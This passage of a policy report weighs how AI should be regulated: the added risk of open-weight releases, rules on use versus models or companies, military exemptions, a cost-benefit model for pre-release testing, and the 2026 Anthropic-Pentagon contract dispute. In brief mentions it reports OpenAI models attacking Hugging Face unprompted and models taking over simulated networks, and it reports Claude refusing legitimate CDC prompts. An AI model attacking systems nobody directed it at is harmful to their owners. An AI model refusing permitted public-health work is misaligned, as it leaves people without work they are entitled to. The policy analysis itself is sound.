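So publication adds 396. But if a rival has already published an equally capable model, the same person can already do that damage, so a second release adds almost nothing. Withholding the second model would deprive everyone of its benefits without making them noticeably safer. I think this is a good reason to judge the second developer less harshly than the first.

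 The risk of 400 is still there, though, whoever published first.

The measure also depends heavily on the baseline. If each release is allowed to add up to 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before, ten releases can each pass and together raise the risk by 63 per cent. Comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date would avoid this, but assessors would eventually attribute to new models dangers that already existed.

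The choice of test also affects how much publishing a model seems to add. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below an open model from DeepSeek on Moonshot's exploit test, which suggests that publishing it added very little, but it was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, which suggests that it added a lot. The tests measure different skills, so an assessor who had seen only one could have defended either conclusion, depending on which one it was.

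Comparisons made at release also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that they can't settle how much harm may follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and it proposes setting triggers for new evaluations. It reserves the most intensive pre-release checks for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. Open models have so far trailed the best closed ones, so few would receive these checks.

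Added risk is therefore a sensible basis for deciding whether to publish, although Kapoor and colleagues say their method is incomplete even for that, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits. Using added risk this way doesn't refute the argument about exemptions, because somebody still has to find out what the model can do, whatever its users intend, to work out what a release adds. They have to do this before publication if the answer is to affect the decision.

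Publishing the weights weakens the argument against exempting an army from assessment in one case. If the army downloads a public model and uses it unchanged, the exemption adds little to the danger from the weights themselves, because everyone else has access to them too. Once the army trains the model further, that is no longer true, and an assessor has to compare the army's version with the public one.

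## Would rules on use do the job instead?

When an army runs a public model unchanged, how its soldiers use it is what matters. Many people think AI policy in general should start from how models are used, and that rules should apply to the people who use them, not the models themselves.

### Hammers and internet protocols

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues for rules on use by pointing to how the law treats older technologies. No single law governs how companies build computers, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable for it. When Congress passed a law in 1992 that helped the internet grow, it placed no requirements on TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the courts punish the attacker, and lawmakers don't create special rules for hammer factories.

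Perault also worries that rules on models would weaken competition and leave customers with fewer choices, because a startup can't put dozens of lawyers and engineers to work on a complicated statute as a large company can. Such rules would also do nothing directly for victims, because a fraudster is just as guilty with AI as without it. Perault would rather pay for technical training for prosecutors.

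Perault wrote this for the venture capital firm a16z, but people who build models have said much the same. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argued in 2023 for regulating applications. Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), compares the creator of a model to the developer of a web browser or a calculator, who cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm. Howard warns that if creators were liable for such harm, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make general-purpose tools.

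Rules on use work well for fraud, discrimination and most of the other harm that people do with AI, because the conduct is usually illegal already and the culprit is often within reach of a court. They work badly when there is nobody to prosecute, or when the damage is more than those responsible could pay for. No user told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. American fraud law will do little to deter a foreign group that steals a model's weights. And a firm with assets of €50 million can lose no more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent an accident that would cost other people €2 billion than one that would cost them €50 million.

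Lawmakers have often regulated an object itself, not just how people use it, when one misuse or accident could kill a lot of people. Many countries require a licence to keep explosives, and an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers.

Rules on use are not necessarily lighter than rules on models, either. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think they can be much more onerous, because they raise costs for every business that adopts AI and so discourage adoption. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* points to the same problem. A rule on hiring software applies to every employer who buys the software, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems.

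Some supporters of rules on use also want special treatment for the most dangerous abilities. A 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, proposes a separate tier for dual-use hazards. This is sensible, but before a regulator can put a model's use in that tier, somebody has to find out what the model can do.

Where exemptions are concerned, the main problem with regulating only use is that exempting a use removes the only rules that would have applied to it. If a legislature regulates only uses of AI and exempts military ones, AI law doesn't cover the army's model at all. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for models, and these may still apply to the model's supplier.

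### Does safety depend on the setting?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which it will be used. Engineers in other fields take this for granted. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which safety engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Researchers who work on the most advanced AI models, by contrast, typically study dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as instructions for making bombs.

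Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the phishing email. Its text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, and a manager might send the same words to a colleague. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses instead.

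Built-in refusals can also block legitimate users. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners so that the agency could use the model for its mission.

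A request for a complete, working method of making a virus spread more easily between people is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The setting still matters a little, since a vaccine laboratory might have a good reason to ask. But suppose the model cannot tell good requests from bad ones. If an honest use brings a benefit b, a misuse does harm h, and a share q of the requests are misuses, then answering does more good than harm only if

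q < b / (b + h)

With invented figures, an email might be worth €1 to an honest sender and cost the victim €100 if it is phishing. Letting a model write emails does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 1 in 100 are phishing. If the virus method is worth €1 million to the laboratory and does €100 billion of harm in the wrong hands, the limit is about 1 in 100,000. A developer might get below even that by vetting its users carefully, but vetting doesn't prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model.

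Narayanan and Kapoor allow an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, but not for biological weapons. In 2024 they thought that the information was readily available online and that the hard parts were getting the materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. They conceded that a model might help with those steps too, but thought most of the questions would be about ordinary biology. Models have since surpassed experts at helping with virology protocols, so the laboratory work is probably a smaller obstacle now.

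The essay is about safety, though, and the argument about exemptions is about capability. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a hardened network before they know who the customer will be, but they need to know the customer, and much else, to say how likely a break-in is. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, takes a similar middle position. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that a blanket statement excluding either is not useful.

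Narayanan and Kapoor recommend testing capability through red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to give early warning of what real attackers will soon be able to do. Their example is a system that automates a whole cyberattack, from gathering information about the victim to hiding its traces. Two years later, AISI watched models take over entire simulated networks without help.

They also want outsiders to lead this work. A developer that discovers its model is good at hacking, and can't prevent that use, would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product, so it is "much better for them to not find out in the first place". OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss show that a developer will sometimes look anyway. An army may want a model that hacks well, so it would be keen to find out but have little reason to tell anyone else.

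### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should target the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than models or uses. American law already regulates companies this way in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A company might come under the rules once its yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, passed a set amount.

Their case against using a model's properties as the trigger relies heavily on o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason before answering, when many people had expected a much larger training run than GPT-4's. The model did better when it was given longer to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a California bill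 that the governor vetoed the same month.

They also list questions that lawmakers would have to answer before anyone could count training operations consistently. Should a company include the computing it used to produce artificial training data? If a training run fails and the company restarts it from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated part count twice? If a model above the threshold produces a better design, and the company uses that design to train one that falls below it, does the law cover the second model too?

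Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train strengthens the case for rules on companies, because a suitable spending threshold would have covered Anthropic regardless of how it trained them. Such rules can also address things that no test of a model will reveal, such as how a developer guards its research secrets or whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

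On exemptions, this position supports the argument of this report more than it opposes it. A duty on the company can begin before its models have a purpose and continue while its staff use them internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements may still concern the properties of models, so someone would still test the models.

But a rule for businesses that spend heavily on AI misses people who start with someone else's model. EdgeRunner AI needed only a little computing power to turn a small OpenAI model into one for soldiers, and anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without paying for its training. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately exclude narrow systems, which would leave out the drug discovery software that generated designs for nerve agents. The rule would also miss a defence ministry's own laboratory, because it isn't a business. A legislature could extend the rule to such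 laboratories, but it would then face the usual arguments for exempting them.

### Why armies want an exemption

These reasons are serious. A government answers to its voters for the country's defence, and few governments would let a civilian regulator, especially a foreign one, delay a system they thought they needed. Enemies also have reason to steal assessments of military models. If a tester writes that a targeting model confuses two kinds of truck in snow, an enemy who gets the report can use those trucks to mislead the model.

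Speed is also a problem. If the enemy changes its jamming on Monday, a drone unit may need a retrained model by Wednesday, so an 11-week study would be useless to it. This need is already real, since the American military has confirmed using AI in a war, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Armed forces can also say that they already have their own checks. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Its Directive 3000.09 also sets out how officials approve autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic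 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under that requirement, a commander can assess the situation, decide to send the weapon and let it operate alone, without anyone approving each shot.

But these reviews begin with a purpose, so they can miss the same things as civilian rules on use. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any other leading model in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic has described uses in intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, which a directive on autonomous weapons wasn't written to cover. The Congressional Research Service also found that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on the models' reliability.

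The Pentagon does test models before it uses them. The district court found that the department and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model, and that Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise the work. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other models. The testing is therefore independent of the developer, but not of the department that will use the model.

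The Atlantic Council's warning about the market implies that a military exemption may help an army less than it hopes. If a company builds one model for both banks and soldiers, civilian law will already have shaped the product the soldiers get.

Secrecy and speed are mostly reasons to choose the assessor carefully. Inspectors with security clearance could work inside the ministry, report to someone other than the commander who wants the model, and check small updates after the unit has started using them. Sovereignty is a good objection to a foreign regulator but a weak one to a country's own legislature. Congress already requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and this requirement does not give it command of the army.

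### From a hazard to a duty

An assessment wouldn't remove the hazard that remains at the end of the argument about exemptions. The model can do the same things after the test as before, and the only change is that somebody knows about it. So the fact that the hazard remains doesn't imply that the law should require an assessment.

An example with made-up numbers helps to show what else a duty needs. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance (p) that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with that ability would do €500 million of harm on average (L) if its owner took no precautions. Precautions such as tighter security and fewer users would cost €100 million (C) and prevent 80 per cent of the harm (r). Taking them without knowing whether the model has the ability would be a waste, because they would prevent only €40 million of harm on average.

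Now add a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models (s) and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless ones (f). If the owner takes precautions only after an alarm, the average gain in millions of euros is

p × s × r × L − C × (p × s + (1 − p) × f) = 32 − 17 = 15

So the test is worth running if it costs less than €15 million, with the cost of any delay included.

That result depends on the test being informative. If it raised alarms as often for harmless models as for dangerous ones, the owner would learn nothing from it. Real AI tests are better than that but far from perfect. For example, Irregular and AISI tested the same OpenAI model and formed rather different impressions of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still value early, uncertain evidence, because they think the main task of regulation for now may be to help policymakers and the public understand the risks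 at all.

Someone must also be able to act on the test's result. Once the weights are public, precautions by the original developer prevent almost nothing, so r falls towards zero and the value of the test to that developer falls with it. METR could criticise Anthropic's risk report but not halt a training run. An army is in a good position to act because it can give orders to cut the number of users, guard the weights and repair its own networks. It may be less willing to warn a hospital about a flaw that the model has found, and the hospital can't act without that warning.

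The third condition is that the gain justifies the cost. For an army at war, avoiding a week's delay might be worth more than the €15 million in the example, but in peacetime it might be worth very little. People who disagree about military exemptions often disagree more about how much that time is worth than about computer science.

Even a worthwhile test need not be required by law, since the owner may run it voluntarily. The case for requiring it is stronger when the harm would fall on other people. Suppose the army in the example counts only half of the €500 million, because the other half would fall on foreign companies and hospitals. By its own count, the precautions after an alarm would save it about €94 million on average and cost it €100 million. It would have no reason to act on the alarm, or to pay for the test. For everyone together, the test would still be worth €15 million.

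### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Sellers can also limit use by contract, and a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was an unusually public test of such limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use these versions for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". The district court found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

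In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone. The company also believed that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

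The Pentagon's side is easy to understand, because voters choose a government, not a software supplier, to decide how the country fights. An official said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception, which is hard to imagine during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

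Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
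|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused |
| 27 February | President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 26 March | A federal court in California temporarily blocked the measures before it |
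| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another statute |
| 27 August | The Californian court ruled for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), one of the three appeals judges dissented. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the responsibility of Hegseth, the defence secretary, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic complains in its petition that this gives him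 "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the government in three earlier cases.

At the hearing in May, two judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI was part of the risk. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If unpredictability is the worry, it applies equally to whatever replaces Claude, so testing all the models would be a better response than changing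 supplier.

The limits clearly had some force, since the Pentagon would hardly have fought so hard to remove terms it was happy to ignore. But they bound the Pentagon only while it wanted Claude on those terms. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within hours, and in September, Vincent reported, it was about to finish moving all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

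The limits also had little to do with the most dangerous things Claude could do. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because the model was not capable enough, and the company had already agreed to offensive cyber operations. Even if the Pentagon had obeyed both limits, a thief who copied the weights would still have had a model that could hack.

The government's ban was narrower than it first sounded. Justice Department lawyers said in court that the designation Lin was reviewing would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In April, weeks after Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security, news reports cited by Lin indicated that the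 NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, had begun deploying Claude Mythos Preview.
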